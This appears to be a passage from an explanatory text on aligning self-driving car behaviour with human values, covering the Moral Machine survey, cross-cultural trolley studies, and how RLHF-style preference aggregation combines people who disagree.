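Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that inferring rewards from behaviour cannot by itself make a system ethical, because the system copies people's vices. They imagine a shopper who sees a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to them. Buying it brings a gain of 30, while stealing it brings 60 minus a penalty of 100 if the shopper gets caught, or 60 − 100p on average, where p is the probability of getting caught. A shopper who cares about nothing else will steal whenever p is below 0.3. A program that watches such shoppers and infers their reward correctly will learn to shoplift. Better data about the same shoppers would not help, because the program's inference is already correct.

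Few researchers would defend copying only behaviour, as the blog post *AI Ethics* (2017) concedes while making similar criticisms. Asking people for their judgements also avoids the simplest cases, because even a shoplifter may agree that shoplifting is wrong. But the objection still applies to a car that learns courtesy only from recorded traffic. If most drivers refuse to let anyone in, the car will learn to refuse too.

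Arnold and colleagues also point out that some norms depend on what happened earlier. *AI Ethics* gives the example of rent, which a tenant owes only if they have not already paid it that month. Where drivers take turns at a merge, whether a car should let another in depends on whether the car ahead has just done so. A reward based only on present positions and speeds can't express this. Designers can add what the car ahead did as a feature, but then they need to know about the norm before the program can learn it.

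Arnold and colleagues propose that systems should store norms explicitly, in a logical language, and maximise reward only among the actions that satisfy those norms as well as possible. They consider it unworkable for programmers to write all of morality by hand, so a system could instead learn norms from spoken instructions or from observation, as long as people could then inspect and correct those norms. This works well for the shoplifting example, because almost everyone accepts the norm against theft. It helps less with the cyclist and the passenger, where people disagree about what the norm should be. Critics could read the norm and see which side the designers took, but the designers would still have to justify their choice.

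Researchers who survey the public have a different reason for taking its views seriously. Bonnefon and colleagues write that manufacturers and regulators need to be consistent, avoid public outrage and not discourage buyers. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, a page about the Moral Machine survey, likewise presents such experiments as a way to help manufacturers and regulators understand public psychology. On this view, designers should know what people think but do not have to follow the majority.

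Acceptance matters because a car can't prevent crashes if nobody will ride in it. But this argument gives mistaken opinions as much weight as sound ones, so a company can use it to work out what people will tolerate, but not what it should do. It also gives the most influence to people who have something to withhold. Customers can refuse to buy a car that endangers its passengers, so they have more influence than cyclists, who can't refuse to let a car overtake them.

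Public judgement can also be evidence about what is right. If most people think a manoeuvre is unfair, including many who would benefit from it, the designers have probably overlooked something. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers collect it. A single answer from someone imagining themselves as a passenger deserves little weight. It deserves more if the person repeats it a week later, still gives it when imagining themselves as a cyclist, and can explain it. Such answers cost more to collect than clicks, which may be why large surveys seldom ask for them.

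The passenger's own ratings are enough for features that affect only the passenger, such as how smoothly the car brakes at an empty junction, but the passenger's wishes cannot settle how much the car may burden other people. The participants in the kidney interviews seemed to see the limits of their own views. Although 13 of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

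Even stable, well-considered judgements could be wrong. Someone who defends Germany's ban on weighing people by age has to argue that age should not count, and the number of people who would rather save the young does not refute that argument.

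## How far moral trade-off judgements vary between populations

Many of the surveys described so far included only Americans, but a company may sell the same car in fifty countries. If people elsewhere judge moral trade-offs differently, a reward function fitted to American answers will be wrong for them.

The largest study of this question used the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill. Awad and colleagues published the results in October 2018, covering 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

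### What the Moral Machine asked

Visitors saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters such as a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

Awad and colleagues used these clicks to estimate how much each of nine attributes mattered.

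| Choice between | Players tended to favour | Strength worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and pets | Humans | Strong |
| More and fewer lives | More lives | Strong |
| Young and old | The young | Strong |
| Legal and illegal crossing | Those crossing legally | Moderate |
| Executives and homeless people | Executives | Weaker but clear |
| Fit and unfit people | The fit | Weaker but clear |
| Women and men | Women | Weaker but clear |
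| Pedestrians and passengers | Pedestrians | Weak |
| Staying on course and swerving | Staying on course | Weak |

Each session had 13 scenarios, two for each of six attributes (species, number, age, status, fitness and gender) and one that was completely random. In an age scenario, the two groups had the same number of people and the same mix of men and women, but one group was younger. The site then randomized which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The older group was therefore as likely as the younger one to be jaywalking, so if players spared the younger group more often, age was the reason.

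### What an effect of 0.49 means

The *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) is the change in the probability of a choice when one attribute changes, averaged over all the others. For age, it was:

share of decisions that spared the younger group − share that spared the older group = 0.49

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0.49 for age is the share of choices that spared the younger group minus the share that spared the older group. One group always survives, so the two shares add up to 1. If p is the share that spared the younger group, then p − (1 − p) = 0.49, which gives p = 0.745. Players therefore spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. An AMCE of 0 would mean that an attribute had no average effect on players' choices, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that it decided every choice.

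As with the choices between merges, the figure does not show whether every player tends to spare the young, or whether about half always do and the rest ignore age.

The AMCE also depends on how often the other attributes occur. Suppose that players spare the younger group 90% of the time when it is crossing legally and 60% of the time when it is jaywalking. If both situations are equally common, the average is 75% and the AMCE is 0.50. If the younger group is jaywalking in four fifths of the scenarios, the average falls to 66% and the AMCE to 0.32, even though the players' judgements are the same. The Moral Machine generated its scenarios at random rather than drawing them from accident records, so the same judgements applied to real crashes could give a different AMCE.

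### Three groups of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 that had at least 100 respondents and calculated the nine effects for each. They then used a program that starts with every country on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar ones. It produced three large groups:

- The Western group contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern group contains Japan and Taiwan as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
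- The Southern group contains Latin America, France, and some territories with French influence.

A clustering program finds groups in any data, so the fact that it found groups here matters less than the fact that they broadly match a cultural map other researchers had drawn from surveys of people's values.

The preferences for sparing young people and people of higher status were both weakest in the Eastern group and strongest in the Southern one. The Southern group also had a much weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets, and a strong preference for sparing women and fit people. All three groups had a similar moderate preference for sparing people crossing legally, and a similar weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

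The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the more its players' choices tended to differ from American ones, with a rank correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. Other features of a country also correlated with particular preferences.

| Countries with more of this | Had a stronger preference for sparing | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | More lives, and the young | 0.50 and 0.43 |
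| Income per person | People crossing legally | 0.34 |
| Rule of law | People crossing legally | 0.30 |
| Economic inequality | People of higher status | 0.41 |
| Good health and survival prospects for women | Women | 0.29 |

Awad and colleagues suggest plausible reasons for some of these links. For instance, collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older people, and people who live with weak institutions see rules broken more often and may be more tolerant of jaywalkers. But these are moderate correlations between national averages, and the researchers do not claim to have found the causes.

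The figures for the smallest countries are also imprecise. If 101 people each complete one session, they make about 200 decisions about age, and chance alone could easily make their country's measured effect 0.12 too high or too low. The most heavily represented country had 448,125 participants, so chance hardly affects its figure.

### Strength and direction

The groups differ mostly in how strongly they hold the same preferences. In Awad and colleagues' charts, the effect for sparing the young is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in most countries, which means that players there spare the younger group about 70% to 80% of the time.

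Many people have met these results in a form that makes the gaps look larger. The Moral Machine's public website rescales each effect so that the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1:

score = (country's effect − weakest effect) / (strongest effect − weakest effect)

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, use these scores to check whether language models treat countries differently. For sparing more lives, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Ng and Kasneci point out that players in every country on the website prefer on balance to spare more people, the young and those of higher status, so Japan's score does not mean that players there are indifferent to the number of deaths. Countries differ in how readily their players let these preferences override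 others, "not in direction". If the effects ran from 0.4 to 0.6, for example, Japan's score would mean that players there spared the larger group 70% of the time, and the American score would mean 77%.

Awad and colleagues' chart of the three groups has a similar problem because it shows standardised scores. For each attribute, they subtracted the average of all countries from each country's effect and divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries are spread. Suppose the average effect is 0.50 for one attribute, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.10 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A country with effects of 0.40 and 0.08 is two standard deviations below average on both, so the chart shows two equal gaps. But that country spares the favoured group in 70% of decisions on the first attribute, compared with an average of 75%, and in 54% on the second,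 compared with 55%. Standardising is sensible for sorting countries into groups, since otherwise the attributes with the widest spread would dominate, but it hides how large the differences are.

Even when populations agree on the direction of a preference, differences in its strength can matter to a reward designer. Under the logistic formula, an option chosen 80% of the time has a reward about 1.4 higher than the alternative, and one chosen 70% of the time has a reward about 0.85 higher. Suppose these are the values of sparing a child instead of an elderly person in two countries, and that each additional life is worth 1 in both. A car that always takes the option with the higher reward will spare one child over one elderly person in both countries. If it has to choose between one child and two elderly people, it will spare the child under the first country's reward and the two elderly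 people under the second's. Differences in strength therefore change what the car does only when two preferences conflict, which is when a designer needs weights.

At most about 3 million of the Moral Machine's 39.6 million decisions directly test how people weigh age against the number of lives, because only the completely random scenario in each session could set the two against each other. Researchers can still estimate all the weights together. For example, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of voting, fits 24 weights for each of 137 countries and treats each country as a single voter.

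Disagreement within each country is larger than the gap between most countries' averages. Even where players spare the young most consistently, about a fifth of decisions go the other way. Players' backgrounds explain very little of this disagreement, so they give a designer little help in predicting which side a person will take. Awad and colleagues examined the answers of 492,921 people who also gave their age, gender, income, education, politics and religious views. None of these changed any preference by as much as 0.1. The largest effects were that more religious people were more inclined to spare humans over pets (by 0.09 for each standard deviation of religiosity) and that men were less inclined than women to spare women (by 0.06). Men still preferred on balance to spare women, and older respondents still preferred to spare the young.

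### Who played the game

People found the Moral Machine website because it went viral, rather than being recruited as a representative sample. Most of those who completed its survey were men, had been to college, and were in their twenties or thirties.

Awad and colleagues accept this criticism and warn policymakers not to treat their data as the final word. To test how much it matters, they reweighted the American answers to match the US population in gender, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the choice between pedestrians and passengers. They also argue that their results would not line up with known cultural groups and economic statistics if the data were unreliable.

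Reweighting the Moral Machine sample to match census demographics helps, but it cannot correct for traits the census does not record. A 60-year-old who chooses to answer online dilemmas about killing pedestrians may differ from other 60-year-olds in such traits. The data contain real differences between countries but may not measure their size accurately. Young graduates with internet access probably resemble one another across countries more than the general populations do, so the Moral Machine may understate how much countries differ.

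Some studies have included people whom online surveys miss. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that small-scale farmers in one Nicaraguan community were very willing to sacrifice one person to save five. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which indigenous people from a remote valley in Papua were less willing than Canadians to make such sacrifices. These results suggest that people whom online surveys miss don't all differ from the Moral Machine's players in the same way, though two communities can't represent them all.

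Players may also have misread the cartoons, since a small icon may not clearly show a doctor or an executive. Players could click for a written description, and Awad and colleagues compared those who did with those who did not. The preferences had the same direction and almost the same order in both groups, and they were stronger among people who had read the text, so unclear pictures had not inflated them. The three clusters of countries also appeared among people who had seen only the pictures. This answers the worry about misreading, but it doesn't show that people would choose the same way if they took the deaths as seriously as real ones.

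### When people can choose equal treatment

The most damaging criticism is that players had to choose which group to kill and could not say that the car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, offered people that option. They randomly divided about 2,350 people from the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble the two populations, into two groups. The first group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men, while the second could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

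In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, and the overall results closely matched the Moral Machine's. In the second group, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except whether to save more people or fewer. About 80% chose it when asked about saving children or elderly people. In a separate survey, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only factors such as the number of people to one that also considered age, gender and status.

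Bigman and Gray illustrate their objection with a thought experiment. If the Moral Machine had forced players to choose between black and white people, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues agree that how a question is asked affects the answer, but object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's survey. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have been worded to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run another survey with a more neutral third option, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by at least 16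 percentage points on half of the questions. Support remained very high for gender, fitness and status, but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

Awad and colleagues also point out that players who thought age should not matter could have ignored it and decided on other grounds, such as whether the car would have to swerve. If 80% of players had done that, the effect for age could not have exceeded 0.20, even if everyone else always spared the young, but it was 0.49. But many players may never have thought of ignoring age when the two groups on their screen differed in little else.

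The reply adds evidence that the original article left out. After their 13 decisions, players could set a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The sliders started at positions estimated from each player's own choices. Of the players who saw the sliders, 585,531 (more than 99%) moved at least one.

| Choice between | Forced choice | Most common slider answer | With a "treat equally" option |
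|---|---|---|---|
| More and fewer lives | Strongly favours more | Favours more | Equality was not the most common answer |
| Young and old | Strongly favours the young | Favours the young | About 80% equal |
| Legal and illegal crossing | Moderately favours legal | Favours legal | 53.1% favour legal (neutral wording) |
| Higher and lower status | Favours higher status | Equal | 84.7% equal (neutral wording) |
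| Fit and unfit people | Favours the fit | Equal | 88.8% equal (neutral wording) |
| Women and men | Favours women | Equal | 92.6% equal (neutral wording) |

Respondents favour saving more people under every method, and under the two methods that allow equal treatment, they judge that status, fitness and gender should not count. Awad and colleagues treat the players' preference for saving executives over homeless people as a possible bias that the players would not want a car to act on.

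It remains unclear whether people want age to count. People who have just made 13 choices between visible victims favour the young, while most people asked a general policy question choose equality. The sliders' starting positions may have kept the first group close to their earlier choices, and the wording of the policy question may have pushed the second group towards equality. Supporters of Germany's ban on weighing people by age can cite the policy answers as evidence of public support, while opponents can cite the slider answers.

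### Trolley cases in 42 and 45 countries

Other researchers have used an older set of dilemmas to compare countries. In each dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley would stop only because it hit the one person. In the Footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path.

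In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three versions of the trolley problem. On average, 81% would sacrifice one person to save others in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. This order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied considerably. Americans were among the most willing in the West to sacrifice the one person, while people in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East. Studies that compare only the United States with China or Japan have therefore probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

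People accepted the sacrifice more often in countries with high *relational mobility*, where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations for the three cases were between 0.56 and 0.67. Awad and colleagues explain this by arguing that others tend to distrust someone who endorses such a sacrifice, and that this distrust does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If they are right, part of the variation between countries may reflect what people feel able to say, although social pressure could also change what they think.

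These data come from visitors to the Moral Machine website, about a third of them young, college-educated men, so the study does not independently confirm the car results. For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) asked their own sample of 27,502 people in 45 countries to rate sacrifices from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). When the sacrifice required using one's own strength against the victim, ratings fell by 0.59 points in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in Southern ones.

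Bago and colleagues also tested a pattern that earlier research had found among Americans, in which using force matters more to people's judgements when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. The evidence was strong in the West and inconclusive elsewhere, but the samples outside the West were too small to show whether this reflects a cultural difference. The researchers needed 1,800 people in each group of countries and had only 323 in the East and 690 in the South after excluding 81% of all participants from the main analysis, most often because they already knew this kind of dilemma. The study found no strong link between a country's collectivism and its participants' answers, which is a reason for caution about explaining the Moral Machine's results by individualism alone.

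In a smaller study, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) asked English and Chinese participants how likely they were to act in the Switch and Footbridge cases, and how many people out of 100 they thought would find the action acceptable. Both groups were less willing to act than their estimates of other people's approval would suggest. This gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who were also less willing to pull the switch. Whether the trolley would kill people or only injure them without lasting effects made no difference in either group.

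This last result complicates turning such answers into a reward. Engineers multiply the probability of a collision by its severity, so a reward would treat five deaths and five temporary injuries very differently. The participants compared one death with five deaths, or one injury with five injuries, and the ratio was the same in both cases. Their answers show how they feel about sacrificing one person for five, but not how many injuries they would accept to prevent a death.

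### Risk instead of certain death

In all these dilemmas, the participants know exactly who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic, since no car can classify pedestrians or predict deaths with certainty. They left uncertainty out to keep the experiment manageable, which is reasonable because it already varied nine attributes. But the omission makes the answers a poor guide to ordinary driving, where a car changes small probabilities by moving half a metre to one side.

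*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reports a survey of nearly 11,000 people in eight countries about a self-driving car that could change its position within its lane. Most participants considered both the likelihood and the severity of an accident, rather than only minimizing its likelihood.

Suppose that on the left of its lane a car has a 10-in-a-million chance of hitting another car, with a severity of 0.2, and on the right it has a 6-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist, with a severity of 0.5. Keeping right minimises the chance of an accident, but keeping left minimises probability multiplied by severity, which is 2 per million on the left and 3 per million on the right. Krügel and Uhl found very similar preferences about such trade-offs in all eight countries they studied, and contrast this with the disagreement about crashes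 in which someone must die.

This evidence is the most relevant to designers of planners, and it is encouraging because people in different cultures seem to reason about road risk roughly as engineers do. However, it does not settle how to divide the risk. Two people who both multiply probability by severity can still choose differently in the earlier overtaking example, where option A had the lower total risk and option B divided the risk equally. Opinions may also vary widely within each of the eight countries, even though the national averages are similar.

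There is much less international evidence on courtesy. Wang and colleagues compared American and German drivers at roundabouts with yield signs, using 51 encounters at two sites. Courtesy may vary more than judgements about injury, because a broken leg is much the same harm everywhere, while whether a driver minds someone cutting in depends partly on what drivers in that town expect of one another. This is still a guess, and testing it would require comparable recordings from many countries.

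### What a reward designer could take from the numbers

An AMCE is the difference between two shares of decisions in a particular mix of imaginary crashes, so an engineer can't copy 0.49 into a reward function as a weight. It doesn't measure how many metres of clearance or seconds of delay anyone's safety is worth. Fitting weights to the individual choices would help with conflicts between the nine attributes, but the players never had to weigh a life against anything else a car trades off, such as its passengers' time.

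The results are more useful for deciding which features to include. Both methods that let people choose equality clearly support leaving out gender, fitness and social status. The results also support a planner that counts the people at risk, since the preference for saving more lives appeared in every country on the Moral Machine's website and held up in the American and British surveys that offered equal treatment. That would favour counting a bus with forty passengers as forty people, although the surveys asked about deaths that were certain, not about adding a tiny risk to a lone cyclist.

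Of the nine attributes, the choice between passengers and pedestrians comes closest to measuring k, the weight of a passenger's risk relative to a cyclist's. Players favoured pedestrians only slightly, by about the same amount in all three groups of countries, and the most common slider setting treated the two equally. This suggests that k is close to 1, but the evidence is weak because this was the only effect whose direction or rank changed when Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers. Mayer and colleagues also found that people's answers to such questions depend on the role they imagine themselves in.

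Fitting a separate reward to each country would achieve little for injuries. Most countries prefer the same things, and a car that followed the local majority would still go against a fifth to a third of the decisions people there made about whether to spare the young or the old. Local fitting makes more sense for courtesy, where customs differ from town to town, but none of the Moral Machine's 39.6 million decisions involves a car that makes someone brake.

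## Combining people who disagree into one reward

Even within one town, people will disagree about which gap a merging car should take. Suppose 60% of surveyed residents prefer the early gap by 2 units of reward, because they dislike waiting, and 40% prefer the late gap by 6 units, because sudden braking frightens them.

The simplest method is to pool the answers and fit one reward. Under the logistic formula, people in the first group pick the early gap 88% of the time and people in the second pick it 0.25% of the time. The early gap is therefore picked in about 53% of all comparisons (0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 0.25%). Its fitted reward is 0.12 higher, so a car that maximises this reward always merges early.

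Averaging the residents' utilities gives the opposite answer. The early gap scores 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2 relative to the late one, so the late gap is better on average. The two methods disagree because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference three times as strong raises the chance that someone picks their favourite only from 88% to 99.75%, so the extra strength barely changes a pooled count.

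The fitting method in this example made a mild majority prevail over a frightened minority, although nobody had decided that it should. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chat assistants, also fits a reward to pooled comparisons and then trains a policy on it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes such training as an implicit rule for combining preferences, not a way to discover a uniquely correct reward.

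### A hidden Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but that the program doesn't see, such as who is answering. They proved that, with hidden context, fitting one reward to everyone's pooled answers ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of options is compared equally often, and that the reward can take any value for each option.

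In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

Pooling is harmless when people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every option, because the fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee this match from comparisons alone, however many there are.

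A Borda count also depends on which options the researchers include. Suppose they add a third manoeuvre, waiting at the end of the ramp for an empty road, and that people always choose according to these rankings:

| | 60% of people | 40% of people |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Early gap | Late gap |
| Second choice | Late gap | Wait |
| Third choice | Wait | Early gap |

The early gap wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two options. The late gap wins only 40% against the early gap but 100% against waiting, for an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward. If waiting were not in the survey, the early gap would win 60 to 40. Whoever picks the manoeuvres for the survey can therefore change which one gets the highest reward by adding one that nobody ranks first.

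Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretend that they would rather wait than take the late gap, the late gap's average falls to 40%, waiting's rises to 50%, and the early gap wins with 60%.

People can gain by lying here because the car always takes the option with the highest reward. Chat assistants usually choose at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, such a system has the same average effect as one that answers each question by asking a randomly chosen person from its training data. If people choose consistently, nobody can gain by lying to such a system. A car built this way would take the early gap at 53% of such merges and the late gap at the rest, and the driver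 behind could not predict which.

### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by *distortion*. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use a number β for how reliably people choose the option they like better. In the merging example, β is 6:

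| | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for the 60% | 1/3 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Pooled fitting picks the early gap and so delivers half the best average, a ratio of 2.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 3 when β is 6. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority badly wants one option and cares about nothing else, while everyone else slightly prefers all the others. They balance the groups so that every comparison comes out at 50%. The answers then look like coin flips, and a program has no way of telling which option the minority wants.

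For pooled fitting, the distortion is at most the square of this figure, or about 9. But practical RLHF also keeps the trained model close to the original, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β.

An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, does not use a reward. It looks for a policy, possibly randomised, that no other permitted policy would beat in an average comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the restriction. It would still take the early gap in the merging example, because with two options it chooses what the 53% prefer.

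These are worst cases, and results for real populations may be much better. The ratios also depend on setting each person's less preferred gap at zero. But the proof for single comparisons suggests asking each person several questions and recording who gave which answers. A program can then look for patterns within each person's answers, which are lost when the data are pooled.

### A vote among models of the voters

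Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. For each visitor, they fitted a weighted sum of 23 features, such as the number of girls, doctors or dogs in a group. In principle, a car facing a dilemma could then combine the choices predicted by all 1.3 million models in a vote.

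That would take too long in an emergency, so the researchers averaged the weights into one summary model. They proved that if the summary model describes society's preferences, an option with the highest score wins under nearly every common voting rule. The car therefore only has to calculate one weighted sum for each option.

Averaging the weights of individual models can give a different result from a vote among them. In the merging example, 60% of the individual models rank the early gap higher, so it wins the vote, but the averaged weights favour the late gap. Such conflicts seem to be rare in these data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model agreed with an estimated vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options and 95.1% when there were ten.

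This test doesn't show that the models represent the voters. Each voter had answered only about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights to fit. In simulations with ten features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per person led to the right winner 84% of the time, and models fitted to 100 did so 92% of the time. Averaging weights also gives more influence to people who answer very consistently, because their fitted weights are larger.

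Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people. This works for random errors but not for biases that people share. For example, a system trained on the forced choices will probably inherit the players' apparent bias towards executives over homeless people.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) also points out that removing a feature such as race by hand is itself an ethical choice, so the result no longer comes purely from the voters. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the approach treats survey data as a substitute for moral facts. Noothigattu and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that ethicists have not agreed on the moral facts and that the vote would be used only when every technical and legal option has failed. That is a reasonable defence of having a fallback, but it does not show that the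 vote gives the right answer.

A later project they describe seems more promising. It asked a few dozen people involved in a Pittsburgh food charity, including donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, which organisation should get each donation. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and models of their preferences predicted about 90% of their choices. Unlike most players of an online game, these voters knew the subject and were affected by the results. A similar panel on merging would need to include lorry drivers and cyclists as well as robotaxi customers.

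### Protecting the people who lose most

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes learning a separate reward for each group, then training the policy to make the worst-off group's score as high as possible. With the utilities from the merging example, the resulting policy takes the early gap three times out of four. The impatient group gets ¾ × ⅓ and the frightened group gets ¼ × 1, so both get 0.25. The average is also 0.25, compared with 0.4 if the car always took the late gap.

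This rule is meant to protect the worst-off group, but it makes the car side mostly with the group that cares less, because that group's utility can never rise above one third. The car would behave the same way whether the frightened people were 1% of the population or 99%. If the designers rescaled the utilities so that each group's favourite counted as 1, the car would split its merges evenly. The results of such a rule depend heavily on how the designers compare one group's scale with another's.

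In a milder version, Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise average welfare on condition that nobody falls below a chosen floor, which amounts to giving extra weight to the people who otherwise would. They tested this on 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot responses. Pooled fitting, and even maximising average welfare, left some people worse off than if the system had picked responses at random. A floor prevented this, but making it stricter lowered the average, mainly because satisfying a few people's preferences made everyone else worse off.

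In the merging example, the car would have to pick each gap exactly half the time to guarantee that nobody does worse than under random choice. This kind of guarantee works better across many different decisions, because each group can then get its way on the ones it cares about most.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible rewards for each option instead of one number, so that disagreement stays visible. A wide range suggests that people may be judging by different standards. They tested the method on comparisons of chat responses, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labelling which were which. The observed features explained 53% of the variation in reward for the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% for the two halves separately, so the method detected the conflict.

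The researchers then used prompts written to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. When the researchers ranked each answer by a point near the bottom of its range, one of the new models favoured the harmful answer in 13% of cases, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. When they ranked answers by the average of the range, it favoured the harmful answer in 32% of cases. The improvement therefore came from being cautious about disputed answers, which learning the range made possible.

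A car cautious in this way would take the late gap, because the early one is terrible for 40% of people. But Siththaranjan and colleagues used the lowest 1% of the range, which on a road could let one person in a hundred veto a manoeuvre, even if that person had clicked the wrong button by mistake. And if every option has someone who hates it, caution alone does not determine whose objection should count.

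### Balancing several learned norms

In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) learn a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations and then learn how to weight these rewards. One person compares pairs of the system's runs, and the program adjusts the weights to fit that person's choices. The method aims for a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy would do better on one reward without doing worse on another.

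In a simulated emergency on a small grid, a robot had to escort six lost people and fight a fire. After 25 comparisons, it saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps on the fire. A standard method with 1,000 comparisons saved 5.6 people and spent 12 steps on the fire. The test somewhat favoured the first method, which also had the demonstrations and the handwritten reward for firefighting.

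In a second experiment, which is more relevant to disagreement, one set of demonstrations favoured helping people and another favoured cleaning, but both avoided breaking vases. When the researchers deliberately gave answers that favoured breaking vases, the robot still learned to break fewer of them. If two rewards both discourage breaking vases, no positive weighting of them will favour it, so the person who sets the weights can't easily override what the experts agree on.

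Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that a single expert picks the final trade-off where the demonstrators disagree. If a cyclist and a commuter each taught a car to merge, the method could find a policy that can't be improved for one without making it worse for the other, but a third person would decide how much it favoured the cyclist. The experiments also used simulated demonstrators and answers, based on preferences much tidier than real people's.

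### Separate rewards for regions and users

If people disagree, a company could use a different reward function for each group, as Knox and colleagues suggest for regions. Considering what should change when a car crosses a border is a good way to test which parts of the reward function should vary.

In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist, the car should move over if k, the weight on the passenger's risk, is below 2. If k is 1 in one country and 3 in its neighbour, a car driving from the first to the second moves over just before the border but holds its line just after it. The cyclist's risk of serious injury rises from 2 to 4 in a million, although nothing about either person has changed.

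It makes sense for a car to switch to local customs of courtesy when it crosses a border, because keeping the old ones would confuse everyone behind it. But expecting a close pass doesn't make a cyclist any safer. The only good defence of switching k is that each country has the right to make its own rules, as with speed limits. A company can't use that defence if it fitted k to a local survey, because a parliament or regulator must have set the rule.

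Giving each group its own reward also leaves disagreement within the group unresolved. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves that its method's loss shrinks as a group's members come closer to sharing a favourite option. The proof therefore supports fitting rewards for courtesy to towns with a settled custom more than fitting rewards for moral trade-offs to countries.

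Groups can also overlap. One person may be a cyclist, a pensioner and a resident of Leeds, and ten such groups can form 1,024 combinations, too many to survey separately. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm learns a single policy that adapts to a user's groups and meets the best possible distortion bound for every group at once. The data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it also depends on the size of the smallest group. To serve a group that makes up 1% of the population as accurately as the whole, a company needs about 100 times as many participants.

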